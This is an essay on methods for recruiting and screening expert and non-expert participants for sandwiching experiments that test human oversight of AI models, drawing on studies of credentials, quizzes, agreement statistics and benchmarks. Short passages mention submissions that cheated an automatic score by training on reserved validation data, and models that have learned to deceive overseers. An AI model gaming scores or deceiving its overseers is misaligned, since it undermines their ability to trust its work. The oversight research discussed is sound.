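A degree or licence shows that someone once met a field's requirements, but not how much they remember or whether their course covered the study's topic. A closely matched qualification can still be informative. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, accuracy ranged from 73.1% for people with little work experience to 85% for those with a relevant formal qualification. Qualification and confidence in one's own diagnosis significantly affected accuracy, but work experience and a job focused on wound care did not.

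General academic status may be less useful. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports on 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Accuracy did not clearly differ between professors or doctors and people without those titles, or between university and government staff. People who had published at least one technical report or paper were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence better matched how often they were right.

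Job titles depend on an employer's judgment of someone's work. *Expert and competent non-expert visual cues during simulated diagnosis in intensive care* classified 18 hospital doctors as experts or competent non-experts by the seniority of their posts, on the grounds that a senior post recognises accurate and consistent work over a long period. That is plausible for treating patients in intensive care, but people also get promoted for managing budgets or staying with one employer.

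Even a senior post in the right field may not predict accuracy on a new task. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members in management research. Each read short descriptions of research ideas and judged which of four tiers of journal had published the resulting article. Excluding ties, the majority vote was right on 41.6% of the ideas, compared with 25% for random guessing.

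The study's design may partly explain the editors' low accuracy. Editors normally judge whole manuscripts, but Gong and colleagues had removed the methods and results. Each idea received only 3.2 expert ratings on average, so voting could not cancel out many individual errors. Journal tier is also an imperfect measure of an idea's quality. Even so, an experimenter who assumed that the editors' position made them 90% accurate would have set E, the expert accuracy, almost 50 percentage points too high.

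Evidence on years of experience is mixed. In *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory*, fingerprint examiners remembered prints much better than novices did. Among the examiners, the correlation between accuracy and years of experience was 0.32, which was not significant with 30 people. Experience may therefore distinguish examiners from novices but be of little use for ranking examiners, though a sample this small can't rule out a moderate relationship.

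*The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment* is a counterexample. Among experts who graded a Chinese medicinal fruit, those with longer careers made better judgments, while education and type of work made no detectable difference. However, the paper describes the benefit as accuracy in one place and reproducibility in another, and reproducible judgments can still be wrong.

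Differences in feedback may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. Ten years of experience is probably a better sign of skill in a weather forecaster, who soon finds out whether it rained, than in a lawyer whose badly drafted clauses may never reach court.

Recruiters can also combine several signs of expertise. *Situatedness in Visualization Design* (Parsons, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) selected eleven data visualization designers by their awards, invited talks, team leadership and recognition by peers. Two of the eleven had only two to five years of experience, so a rule based on years alone could have excluded them. This method suits a study of how respected designers work, but for an experiment that scores answers as right or wrong, recruiters also need to know whether respected people are more accurate.

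### What experts think of themselves and their peers

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this with 123 people in six workshops on subjects including public health, animal disease and weed ecology. Some had decades of experience and others almost none. After brief introductions, participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected each person, including themselves, to do on factual questions about the workshop's subject. Each group then answered five to ten questions whose answers the researchers knew.

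Participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Self-ratings and peer ratings of expertise correlated at 0.68 to 0.94 across the workshops, and the correlation was high even where most people were strangers who had heard only a one-minute summary of each other's careers. People with more years of experience also tended to get higher ratings.

These ratings predicted accuracy poorly. Burgman and colleagues correlated them with the size of each person's errors, so a negative correlation means highly rated people made smaller errors. In the first round of answers, the six correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22, and none was significant.

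The results are more consistent with a weak relationship than with none. The six correlations average about −0.18 when weighted by the number of participants. A correlation this weak would help a recruiter very little, because people in the top tenth by reputation should be only about 0.3 standard deviations more accurate than the average participant.

That figure is probably too low for reputation in general. People answered only five to ten questions each, so luck had a large effect on their scores, which weakens any correlation. The organisers had also invited only people with relevant training or experience, which excluded most of those whom reputation would easily have distinguished from experts. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts usually estimate facts in their field better than laypeople do, but conclude that testing is the only way to identify the most accurate people within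 a group of experts.

Self-ratings are therefore an inexpensive way to find people worth testing. They can also help keep knowledgeable people out of a non-expert group, but people may misjudge their own knowledge, and those who want a paid place have a reason to give whatever answer would qualify them.

### Platform filters and approval rates

Online platforms let researchers select people by what they have entered in their profiles. Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues (2026) used Prolific's "Work Function" filter in *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* to survey legal experts, technology experts and the general public about privacy. They counted people whose function was "Legal" as legal experts, people in engineering or information technology as technology experts, and people in the other 18 functions as the general public.

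Mousavi and colleagues required participants to live in the European Union, speak fluent English and have at least 20 earlier submissions with an approval rate of 95% or more. Only 190 active users in the legal category met these conditions. The team wanted 100 participants and got 85. An experimenter who needed specialists in evidence law would have far fewer people to choose from.

The filter records the kind of work people do, which is a loose guide to legal knowledge. A paralegal or an administrator in a legal department might choose "Legal", and so might a divorce lawyer who has never advised anyone on data protection. The filter is just as likely to miss people who do have legal knowledge. A law graduate who went into sales would count as a member of the public, and a recruiter who used the filter to exclude lawyers from a non-expert group would fail to exclude them.

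This looseness matters less in a survey of opinions than in a sandwiching experiment. If half of the 85 people knew little law, their low scores in such an experiment would inflate the share of the gap closed.

Approval rates measure how often earlier researchers accepted a person's work. Requiring a high rate probably removes some careless people, but a researcher who can't easily check answers may approve almost everything. Mousavi and colleagues required a 95% approval rate but still discarded 30 of their 285 participants (10.5%) as inattentive, because their written explanations were missing, very short or inconsistent with their multiple-choice answers. Those 30 included seven of the 85 legal experts.

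### Consistency without an answer key

When nobody has a reliable answer key, researchers can still check whether someone's judgments have the pattern that skill would produce. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argue that an expert must tell different cases apart and treat similar cases alike. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index combines the two requirements in a ratio:

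index = discrimination / inconsistency

To calculate it for numerical ratings, a researcher has a person rate several cases at least twice each. Discrimination is the variance between cases (the "mean square between" of an analysis of variance), and inconsistency is the variance between repeated ratings of the same case.

In an invented example, three candidates each rate four pieces of legal advice twice on a scale from 0 to 100. The first and third pieces are sound and the other two are bad.

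| | First piece (sound) | Second piece (bad) | Third piece (sound) | Fourth piece (bad) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80, 76 | 30, 34 | 60, 64 | 20, 16 | 188 |
| Ben | 60, 40 | 50, 60 | 55, 45 | 40, 60 | 0.1 |
| Clara | 20, 24 | 70, 66 | 40, 36 | 80, 84 | 188 |

For Anna, the variance between cases is 1,501 and the variance between repeated ratings is 8, which gives an index of 188. Ben's ratings differ more between his two attempts than between good and bad advice. Clara prefers the bad advice every time, perhaps because it is longer, but she is as consistent as Anna and gets the same index.

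A low index is therefore good evidence against someone's expertise, but a high one is only weak evidence for it until the researcher has checked at least some of the judgments. The index is most useful for removing people like Ben before they become expert evaluators. It can also identify participants who click at random, because their index is usually around 1 or lower.

Another drawback of the method is that candidates must judge every case twice. They may remember their first rating of a striking piece of advice, which makes them look more consistent than they are. The method is also better suited to people who grade long answers than to people who take a multiple-choice test, because ratings on a scale give more information than right-or-wrong choices.

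### How a quiz misclassifies people

A quiz on the subject measures ability more directly than any credential, but a short one misclassifies many candidates. Suppose researchers give candidates 20 two-option questions and admit as non-experts everyone who scores 12 or lower. A candidate who knows nothing about the subject has a true accuracy of 50%, while one who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest has a true accuracy of 70%.

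If each question is an independent trial, the chance that someone with true accuracy p gets in is

P(admitted) = Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed from k = 0 to k = 12

About 23% of the knowledgeable candidates score 12 or less and are wrongly accepted as non-experts. About 13% of those who know nothing score 13 or more by guessing and are wrongly turned away. With 50 questions and the same 60% cut-off, now a score of 30, these error rates fall to about 8% and 6%.

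Moving the cut-off without lengthening the quiz reduces one error but increases the other. If the researchers admit people with 10 or fewer correct answers out of 20, they let in only 5% of the knowledgeable candidates but exclude 41% of the true novices.

The harm from these errors depends on who applies. For different candidate pools, the table shows the percentage of admitted participants who are knowledgeable and how far answer-or-defer would raise the group's accuracy above pure deference. If the model is right 75% of the time, each knowledgeable participant gains 0.40 × 0.25, or 10 percentage points.

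| Knowledgeable people in the pool (%) | Among those admitted, 20 questions (%) | Gain over deference (points) | Among those admitted, 50 questions (%) | Gain over deference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 10 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 21 | 2.1 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 70 | 38 | 3.8 | 17 | 1.7 |

A 20-question quiz would probably be enough for a surgery study that recruits from the general public, because few candidates know any surgery. If the study recruits nursing students, the same quiz could leave enough knowledgeable people in the group to produce a gain of several points without any supervision of the model. Researchers can estimate the share of knowledgeable people from the quiz scores. If everyone were guessing, only about 13% would score above 12, so a much higher figure means the pool contains people who know the subject.

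By the same arithmetic, a quiz works much less well when researchers use it to find experts in a general pool. Suppose 5% of candidates have a true accuracy of 70%, the rest are guessing, and the researchers accept anyone who answers at least 13 of 20 questions correctly. Only 24% of those who pass will be knowledgeable candidates. The rest will be lucky guessers, because guessers outnumber knowledgeable candidates 19 to 1 in the pool. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 31, the knowledgeable share rises to 45%.

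Credentials are weak proxies for expertise, but they are still useful. If a filter for legal work raised the share of knowledgeable candidates from 5% to 50%, 85% of those who passed the 20-question quiz would be knowledgeable. When recruiting experts, it therefore makes sense to filter candidates by credentials before testing them.

### Choosing the quiz questions

The calculation assumes that the quiz measures the knowledge the study requires. Burgman and colleagues recommend testing experts on the kinds of questions they will answer in the real assessment. They suggest drawing the test questions from unpublished results, earlier case studies and data from other places, so that the answers are known but the candidates are unlikely to have seen them.

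A general law quiz could exclude a criminal lawyer from the non-expert group in a study on contracts, although that person might be suitable. It could also admit a builder who knows nothing about courts but has signed hundreds of contracts. If a study covers several fields, researchers need a separate score for each. Suppose a screening quiz has five two-option questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, and anyone who scores 12 or fewer overall counts as a non-expert. A surgeon who gets all five surgery questions right and guesses the other 15 has exactly a 50% chance of being admitted to a study in which a quarter of the questions are about surgery.

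The quiz also has to match the study's questions in difficulty. People with a little knowledge score as well as specialists on very easy questions, and people with partial knowledge score near chance on very hard ones, even though they might do well on the study's easier questions. The quiz should have the same number of answer options per question as the study, since partial knowledge affects scores differently with two options than with four.

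The screening quiz and the study can't share questions, because candidates may look up a question after the quiz or discuss it with other candidates. Reusing the quiz scores as the unaided baseline would also bias the result, since candidates were selected on scores that partly reflect luck. A simple solution is to write one large set of questions and randomly assign each to the quiz or the study, keeping near-duplicates together. Otherwise, someone who looks up a hearsay rule after the quiz may be able to answer study questions about the same rule.

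Researchers must also decide how to score "don't know" answers. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, 47 people compared pictures of bumblebees and could answer "don't know". More experienced people used that option more often (a correlation of 0.54) and gave fewer wrong answers, but not more right ones. If a 20-question quiz counts only correct answers, a cautious expert with ten right answers and ten "don't knows" gets the same score as someone who guesses every answer and gets ten right. Counting wrong answers separately would distinguish them. Researchers could also require an answer to every question and ask for a confidence rating.

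Another weakness of a quiz for non-experts is that candidates can answer wrongly on purpose if they realize that low scores get them in. Paying for each correct answer and keeping the admission rule private would reduce the temptation. Scores far below chance are also suspicious, since someone guessing at random on 20 two-option questions will score five or fewer only about 2% of the time.

### Low effort and learning

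Careless answers lower a quiz score just as ignorance does. Suppose a lawyer would get 90% of the questions right by reading them, but reads only one in five and clicks at random on the rest. Their expected score is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%, or 58%, and they will get into the non-expert group about two times in three. If the main study pays better or is more interesting, the lawyer may start reading properly, and the improvement would look like a benefit of the model.

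Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, recommend several checks for people who rate AI-written summaries. Raters would first take a language test, then practise with feedback until they had rated at least ten summaries adequately. During the main task, researchers would time the raters and occasionally insert summaries that experts had already rated. Raters' scores could differ from the experts' by one point on a six-point scale.

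These checks suit raters who are supposed to become good at the task. For non-expert overseers, practice with feedback can teach the subject they are meant not to know, and a comparison with expert ratings would exclude honest participants because they lack expertise. Researchers can avoid both problems by having participants practise the protocol on an unrelated subject and by using check questions that anyone who reads them can answer.

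Minimum response times also need care. Gong and colleagues excluded junior researchers who spent less than a minute on a research idea, which seems safe when the task is to read and judge a paragraph. But a fast correct answer to a short factual question may come from someone who knows the subject, so excluding fast participants could remove knowledgeable people from the expert group or hide the fact that some non-experts know the subject. Timing people as they read the questions aloud in a pilot would give a reasonable minimum.

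Learning changes participants in the other direction. Someone who judges 50 debates about contract law will pick up some contract law, particularly if the researchers reveal the answers. If the office workers in the earlier example improved from 55% to 61% unaided during a study, researchers who measured the baseline only at the start would credit the model with six points that came from practice. To avoid this, researchers can spread unaided questions throughout the study or run a comparison group that works without the model for the same length of time. The first option needs fewer participants, but what people learn from the model can carry over into their unaided answers.

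### Web search and undisclosed AI use

A quiz taken at home also measures how willing people are to look up answers. Searching can greatly raise scores, as it seems to have done for the ten people in the Upwork study who worked without the model. If overseers may search the web in the main study, they should be able to search for the same amount of time during the quiz. If searching isn't allowed in the main study, secret searching during the quiz will cause some suitable people to be rejected.

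AI tools make it easier to cheat on a screening test than web search does, because they take less effort and can answer questions the participant doesn't understand. Someone who wants an expert's fee can paste each question into a chatbot. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, they are almost certain to score at least 13 out of 20.

Crowd workers commonly used language models for writing tasks as early as 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers. From keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise AI-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that about 30% did so when given no instructions about language models.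 Asking workers not to use them and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half.

We can't infer from either estimate how many people would use AI on a multiple-choice quiz today. The rate could be higher because the tools have become much better and more familiar, but summarising a text is also the kind of chore that people would hand to a chatbot in 2023, so the rate for a quiz could be lower.

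An invented calculation with the office workers shows how undisclosed use spoils a result. As before, they score 55% unaided, the study's model 75% and pharmacists 95%, so deference closes 50% of the gap. Suppose the oversight method being tested is useless, so that people who follow the rules only match deference, and that 30% of participants in both conditions secretly use a newer model that is right 90% of the time:

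unaided baseline = 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 90 = 65.5%

accuracy with the study's model = 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 90 = 79.5%

share of the gap closed = (79.5 − 65.5) / (95 − 65.5) = 47%

The share has barely changed, because the cheating raised both scores. But the overseers now seem to beat deference by 4.5 points, and a reader would credit them with catching some of the model's errors when the outside model caught them. This problem is probably common in sandwiching experiments, because researchers often have to keep M below E by using a model weaker than the best available, and participants can open a better one in another tab.

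Most countermeasures work only against careless cheating. Disabling copy and paste doesn't stop participants from photographing a question with their phones. Time limits discourage people from consulting a chatbot, but they also disadvantage slow readers, and a good chatbot answers within seconds. Mousavi and colleagues used written explanations to find inattentive people, but an explanation no longer shows that a person was paying attention, since a chatbot can write a fluent one for any choice. Researchers can ask participants afterwards whether they used AI, and make clear that an honest answer won't affect their pay, but they will still miss people who lie.

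Comparing a small supervised group with the online group would at least show how much outside help raises scores. If people from the same pool score 55% on the unaided questions in a room with no other devices and 65% at home, the difference is probably due to outside help. The supervised score should then be the baseline, and the main experiment should probably move into the room too.

### Defining "novice" in advance in a laboratory trial

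Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) dealt with most of these problems in a single study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It tested whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work, so it was not a sandwiching experiment, but it needed participants who really were beginners. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people attempted five tasks, including growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA. About half could use the internet but no language models, and the others could use both.

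Candidates had to be adults who were available for the whole study and knew enough English to follow written protocols. They could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in mammalian cell culture, molecular cloning or qPCR, which measures quantities of genetic material. This experience limit is a better criterion than "no background in biology" because it specifies the skills the tasks required and a threshold that another laboratory could apply. The language requirement kept out people who might have failed only because they couldn't read the instructions.

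The criterion limited participants' practical experience but not their knowledge. Half of the participants came from biological fields, and most were undergraduates. Such a criterion may be acceptable in a study of laboratory technique, but it would be a poor one for a sandwiching experiment with written questions about cell biology.

Hong and colleagues also surveyed participants' experience, scoring it from 0 to 30. The groups averaged 4.4 and 5.0, and about half of those points came from pipetting, the most basic of the skills. They gave the baseline surveys at the fifth session, after participants had started laboratory work, so some of the pipetting scores may reflect what participants had just learned. A survey before the first session would have avoided this.

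Within this group, prior experience did not predict success at growing cells. Each additional standard deviation of experience multiplied the odds of success by 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.43). This is consistent with a successful screen, although the interval is too wide to exclude a moderate effect. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning did predict success, multiplying the odds by 1.91. Participants averaged about 115 on that test, compared with a population average of 100, so they were inexperienced but unusually good at reasoning. A description of the sample should include both experience and reasoning.

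The researchers defined "novice" clearly but still overestimated how well novices would do. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group to complete the three core tasks, but only 6.6% did. For the cloning task alone, they had assumed 58.5%, while the published differences imply that about 18% succeeded. As a result, the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large effect of AI on the core tasks. Even when an experience limit determines who enters a study, researchers can establish U only by running a pilot on the actual tasks.

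The controls against outside help were much stricter than would be possible in an online study. Participants worked on the researchers' laptops and phones, on a network that blocked language models for the internet-only group. The researchers blocked messaging and email for everyone, and participants could read discussion forums but not post questions. Participants also agreed not to study the subject outside sessions. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group later reported occasionally using AI tools for the study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. The true number could be higher, since the figure depends on people admitting they broke a rule.

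The eligibility rule couldn't prevent participants from learning during the trial, and that learning was part of what the trial measured. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 148 hours. The limit for prior laboratory experience was two full working weeks, or about 80 hours, so most participants exceeded it by the end. This didn't bias the comparison between the groups, because both spent the same eight weeks in the laboratory. In a sandwiching experiment of that length, a baseline measured in the first week would be badly out of date by the last.

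The cloning task also gives some evidence on the other half of the definition of a non-expert, the inability to judge the model's work. The language models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used them submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or to know what to ask next. A limit of two weeks' experience seems to have selected people who could not reliably catch the models' mistakes on this task, though the researchers did not test that ability separately. Researchers planning a sandwiching experiment could test it in advance by showing candidates a mixture of correct and incorrect model answers and asking which are which.

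## Who counts as an expert, and what to do when experts disagree

Researchers can give expert candidates the same test, a mixture of correct and incorrect model answers, but here they want people who can tell them apart. An expert evaluator has to be more accurate than both the model and the overseers on the study's own questions.

Evaluators also have to reach their judgments independently of the overseers and the model. Suppose the researchers use the pharmacists' answers as gold labels, but the pharmacists see the model's answers first and accept 10 of its 25 mistakes. If they get everything else right, the model will seem to answer 85 of 100 questions correctly instead of 75, and so will any office worker who deferred to it. An evaluator who quietly asks a chatbot causes the same problem if the chatbot tends to make the same mistakes as the model.

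*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) guarded against this when comparing AI models with human researchers at designing machine-learning experiments. An AI agent wrote the code for everyone, but the humans could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. For *Deep Academic Survey*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked three researchers to rank survey articles that AI systems had written. They removed the systems' names, varied the labels from topic to topic and recruited nobody from their own laboratory or from teams they worked with.

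### Where the correct answers come from

| Source of the correct answers | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Live evaluators | Can judge long or open-ended work | Expensive, and style can sway them |
| Question writers | Know what each question is meant to test | May not notice their own misconceptions |
| Existing datasets | Cheap, and allow comparison with other studies | Quality depends on checks that somebody else made |
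| Panels | Cancel out individual mistakes | Keep the mistakes that members share |
| Proof, test or experiment | Works even if the model outperforms every expert | Available for few tasks, and may measure the wrong thing |

Bowman and colleagues used existing datasets, so they didn't have to hire experts, but they acknowledge that it is hard to tell from labels alone the best result an expert could have got with the model. Specialists may well do better with the model than without it. If so, measuring E without the model underestimates the gap and overestimates the share of it that is closed.

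Borrowed questions also come with their original flaws. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 questions that students collected from free online sources. When Bowman and colleagues tried some of these on people two years later, they found recurring formatting errors. The dataset's maintainers fixed the most systematic ones before the main study. A short pilot with a few specialists would have a good chance of finding such errors in any borrowed dataset.

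### An expert score that nobody measured

The 90% expert accuracy that Bowman and colleagues used for MMLU also came from Hendrycks and colleagues, who estimated it without giving the test to experts. They used the 95th-percentile scores on the exams that supplied the questions, such as around 87% for the US medical licensing exams. For exams without such figures, they made "an educated guess". Their overall estimate was 89.8%.

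That is roughly what a committee would score if each member answered only questions in their own subject and had done better than 19 out of 20 exam candidates. The specialists a researcher can hire are unlikely to be that good. Many took their exams years ago, and most were never in the top 5%. The table shows how the 2022 result for MMLU changes with the assumed expert accuracy. The participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model, which scored 65.6% at best on its own.

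| Assumed expert accuracy (%) | Share closed with the model | Share closed by deferring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 85 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 90 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 95 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

If experts would really score 80%, participants closed four fifths of the gap instead of just over half. A reader could reasonably call four fifths a near success and just over half a partial one.

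Some conclusions don't depend on E. Changing E multiplies every share in a row by the same factor, so if researchers test two protocols on the same people and questions, the better one stays better by the same ratio. The participants' lead of 9.8 percentage points over the best-prompted model doesn't change either. When nobody has measured the experts, researchers should report such differences in percentage points first and then give the share of the gap closed as a range.

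The expert figure for QuALITY, 93.5%, has a firmer basis because real readers answered the questions without a time limit. However, Bowman and colleagues describe it as a team's performance, and the 63% share calculated earlier compares it with individuals. Using the four participants' weighted votes instead raises the share to 83%, or (86.0 − 50.0) / (93.5 − 50.0). For MMLU, using votes lowers the share slightly, to 50%.

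*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes the same mismatch in SuperGLUE, a set of language tests that compares single models with the majority vote of several people. In one test, workers needed only 65% accuracy to qualify, and the majority vote of five workers was right 93.6% of the time. If their errors were independent and each worker were equally accurate, each would be right about 79% of the time, so using 93.6% as the accuracy of one careful person would set E almost 15 points too high.

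### Specialists outside their specialty

Xu and colleagues had two senior doctoral researchers and a research scientist rank survey articles. They call these three evaluators, who had backgrounds in language processing and related areas of AI, domain experts. But nine of the 30 topics were outside computer science, including the discovery of battery materials. Xu and colleagues explain in an appendix that they did not recruit a specialist for every topic or ask the evaluators to verify every technical claim.

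On all nine of these topics, the three evaluators all preferred the new system to a simpler one. They were comparing organisation, analysis, completeness and the use of literature, and someone who knows little about batteries can see that one article has a clearer structure, so their agreement doesn't show that they could judge the science. The evaluators also all agreed about the same two systems on 20 of the 21 computer science topics, so the difference in overall quality was probably easy to see.

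Such evaluators may be good enough for ranking articles by overall quality, as Xu and colleagues wanted to do. They would be a poor choice for a sandwiching experiment in which the overseers had to find false claims about batteries, because the evaluators and the overseers would lack the same knowledge, and both might approve a well-organised article that was wrong.

A study that covers many fields needs a separate group of evaluators for each. Even a doctorate in the general area may be too broad a qualification, as it was for some of the specialists who checked GPQA questions.

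Jaffe and Sherburn matched people to tasks much more closely. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and required research experience directly related to the task. They paid each person to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review before starting. At least two people attempted every task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. This baseline is demanding because the better of two attempts is on average better than a typical one. Jaffe and Sherburn could identify the best attempt only because a program scored them all. Researchers who rely on the experts for their answer key can't identify the best expert this way.

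Readers need enough detail to spot a mismatch themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, requires reports with an expert baseline to state how many people took part, their specific domains and their education or professional experience. It warns that small samples give noisy baselines. If a study spans several subjects, it would also help to report how many experts judged each question and how many of them worked in that question's exact area.

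### When a model overtakes the experts

Even well-matched experts can stop being a useful reference once a model outperforms them. Specialists answering GPQA questions in their own field were right about 74% of the time at best. Vellum, a company that makes tools for AI developers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset. Even allowing for the difference between the two sets of questions, a typical specialist answering alone could not serve as E for this model.

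A model can outscore specialists on a test that specialists wrote, because writing a question is easier than answering it. The writer starts from something they know and builds the question around it, while everyone else has to work out the answer from the question.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used a similar advantage to build datasets for research on oversight. The datasets contain long worked solutions, some correct and some flawed, and for most of the flawed ones an expert has recorded what is wrong. Models made some of the errors, which experts then annotated. Other errors were deliberate. For example, experts wrote the flawed solutions to GPQA Diamond questions themselves.

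The researchers tested how well people and models could recognise flawed reasoning and identify the error. They measured recognition by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of correct items a judge accepts with the share of accepted items that are correct. The table compares the expert baseline with the best model on each measure.

| | Recognition, experts (F1) | Recognition, best model (F1) | Errors identified, experts (%) | Errors identified, best model (%) |
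|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.55 | 0.94 | 34 | 80 |
| Arguments about computer programs | 0.89 | 0.97 | 60 | 77 |
| Law | 0.91 | 0.90 | 59 | 82 |
| Lojban | 0.92 | 0.90 | 87 | 87 |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 85 | 82 |

The baseline for the medical exam questions was a single clinician, whose F1 of 0.55 was not much better than the 0.44 from accepting every solution as correct. Recchia and colleagues point out that a group of clinicians, like the one that created the labels, might have done better. The surgery baseline was a majority vote of three clinicians, and it matched the best model, but the questions were also different, so the vote may not explain the result.

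If the experts perform worse than the model, the easiest solution is usually to switch to a weaker model. Experimenters who want to study a strong model need a better reference than those experts.

A team of experts can be more accurate than its members. Three people who are each right 80% of the time reach 90% by majority vote if their errors are independent, and five reach 94%. But experts often learn from the same textbooks. If an outdated rule leads all of them to the wrong answer on 10% of the questions, no team drawn from that group can score above 90%, however large it is. Adding one member who trained elsewhere may then be more useful than adding two more from the same group.

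More time helps experts most when they know how to find the answer but are rushed. An expert evaluator who would need an hour to trace a calculation shouldn't have to judge it in five minutes. Extra time does less for someone who lacks a concept, and it didn't keep Jaffe and Sherburn's experts ahead of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Although the experts had prepared and had up to 120 hours per attempt, the model was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

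That result didn't undermine *TasteVal*'s scoring, because a program, rather than an expert, measures how well each submission performs on test data. Laboratory experiments and proofs that a computer can verify also avoid relying on experts to recognise good work. In a sandwiching experiment, the researchers would have to hide such a check from the overseers, who could otherwise run it instead of supervising the model. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly showed the models and people designing experiments their scores on one set of data but never on the final test set.

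An automatic check can also reward cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor to look for submissions that had broken the rules to get their scores, then confirmed each case by hand. A third of the invalid submissions involved training on data that the rules reserved for validation. So even a study with an objective score needs somebody who understands the task well enough to recognise cheating.

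For tasks without such a check, annotating errors in advance is probably the best alternative. An expert who plants a mistake in step four of a solution knows it is there, even if few colleagues would have found it. Researchers can then see whether an overseer who rejected the solution found the real flaw or just disliked the conclusion. An overseer can correctly reject a solution without finding the flaw. On solutions to GPQA questions, GPT-4o was about as good as some stronger models at recognising flawed work but worse at identifying what was wrong with it.

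Planted errors have drawbacks too. Recchia and colleagues warn that such errors may differ from those of a model that has learned to deceive. It can also be hard to say exactly where an argument first goes wrong. When the researchers gave the model o3 both the correct and the flawed solutions to GPQA questions, its answer for the location of the first error matched the solution writers' answer only 79% of the time. They used this figure in place of a human baseline, but o3 was also one of the models they were testing, so it isn't an independent expert reference.

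### Why experts disagree

One reason two pharmacists might disagree about whether two medicines are safe together is that one has misremembered an interaction. In that case, the other can show them a reference, and they will usually change their answer. The researchers can then correct the label and keep the question.

Two experts may also give different answers that are each right for a different patient. If the question doesn't mention the dose, one pharmacist may assume a standard dose and the other a high one. The researchers should add the missing fact, or remove the question if they can't. This problem is common in difficult material. In *FindTheFlaws*, experts accepted only 222 of 319 medical exam samples and 120 of 192 Lojban samples as unambiguous and ready to use, but they accepted 212 of 220 surgery samples.

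The pharmacists may also agree that the combination harms one patient in 2,000 but disagree about whether that counts as safe. A reference book won't settle this, because the disagreement is about how much risk is worth taking. The researchers could ask for the size of the risk instead, or define "safe" in advance as a risk below some figure. If the study is about what people ought to accept, a single gold label would present one group's values as fact, so it would be better to report how many experts chose each answer.

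A commenter on Ajeya Cotra's 2021 post argued that people mostly agree about the standards for judging medical advice, so successful sandwiching there wouldn't address the harder disagreements about what a good outcome is. Another commenter replied to similar worries that most human values are too obvious for anyone to think of them as moral questions. The first comment gives recruiters a reason to start with questions on which experts share a standard, and not to claim that the results apply to questions on which they don't.

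After each expert has answered alone, researchers can let them exchange reasons and sources to find out why they disagree. Disagreements caused by error tend to disappear at that point, as do those caused by a missing fact once somebody supplies it. The disagreements that remain often come from different values, though they may also concern open scientific questions.

### Measuring agreement

Before combining experts' answers, researchers need to know how far the experts agree, and a raw percentage can mislead. Suppose 90% of medicine pairs are safe, and two people who know nothing each call 90% of pairs safe at random. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the questions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

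kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. If two pharmacists each call 90% of pairs safe and agree on 90% of the questions, their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The same agreement on a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe pairs would give 0.80.

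Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two people. Xu and colleagues' three evaluators were unanimous on 63 of 72 comparisons, and two of the three agreed on the other nine. On average, a pair of evaluators agreed on 92% of comparisons. But most of their verdicts favoured the same systems, so chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.73.

Agreement can be much lower among experts who judge complex work in their own profession. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of economically valuable work, people in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work and spent over an hour on each comparison. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. If there were no ties and each choice was equally likely, chance agreement would be 50%. Correcting for that would make the gap more noticeable, with a kappa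 of 0.42 between experts and 0.32 between the grader and an expert.

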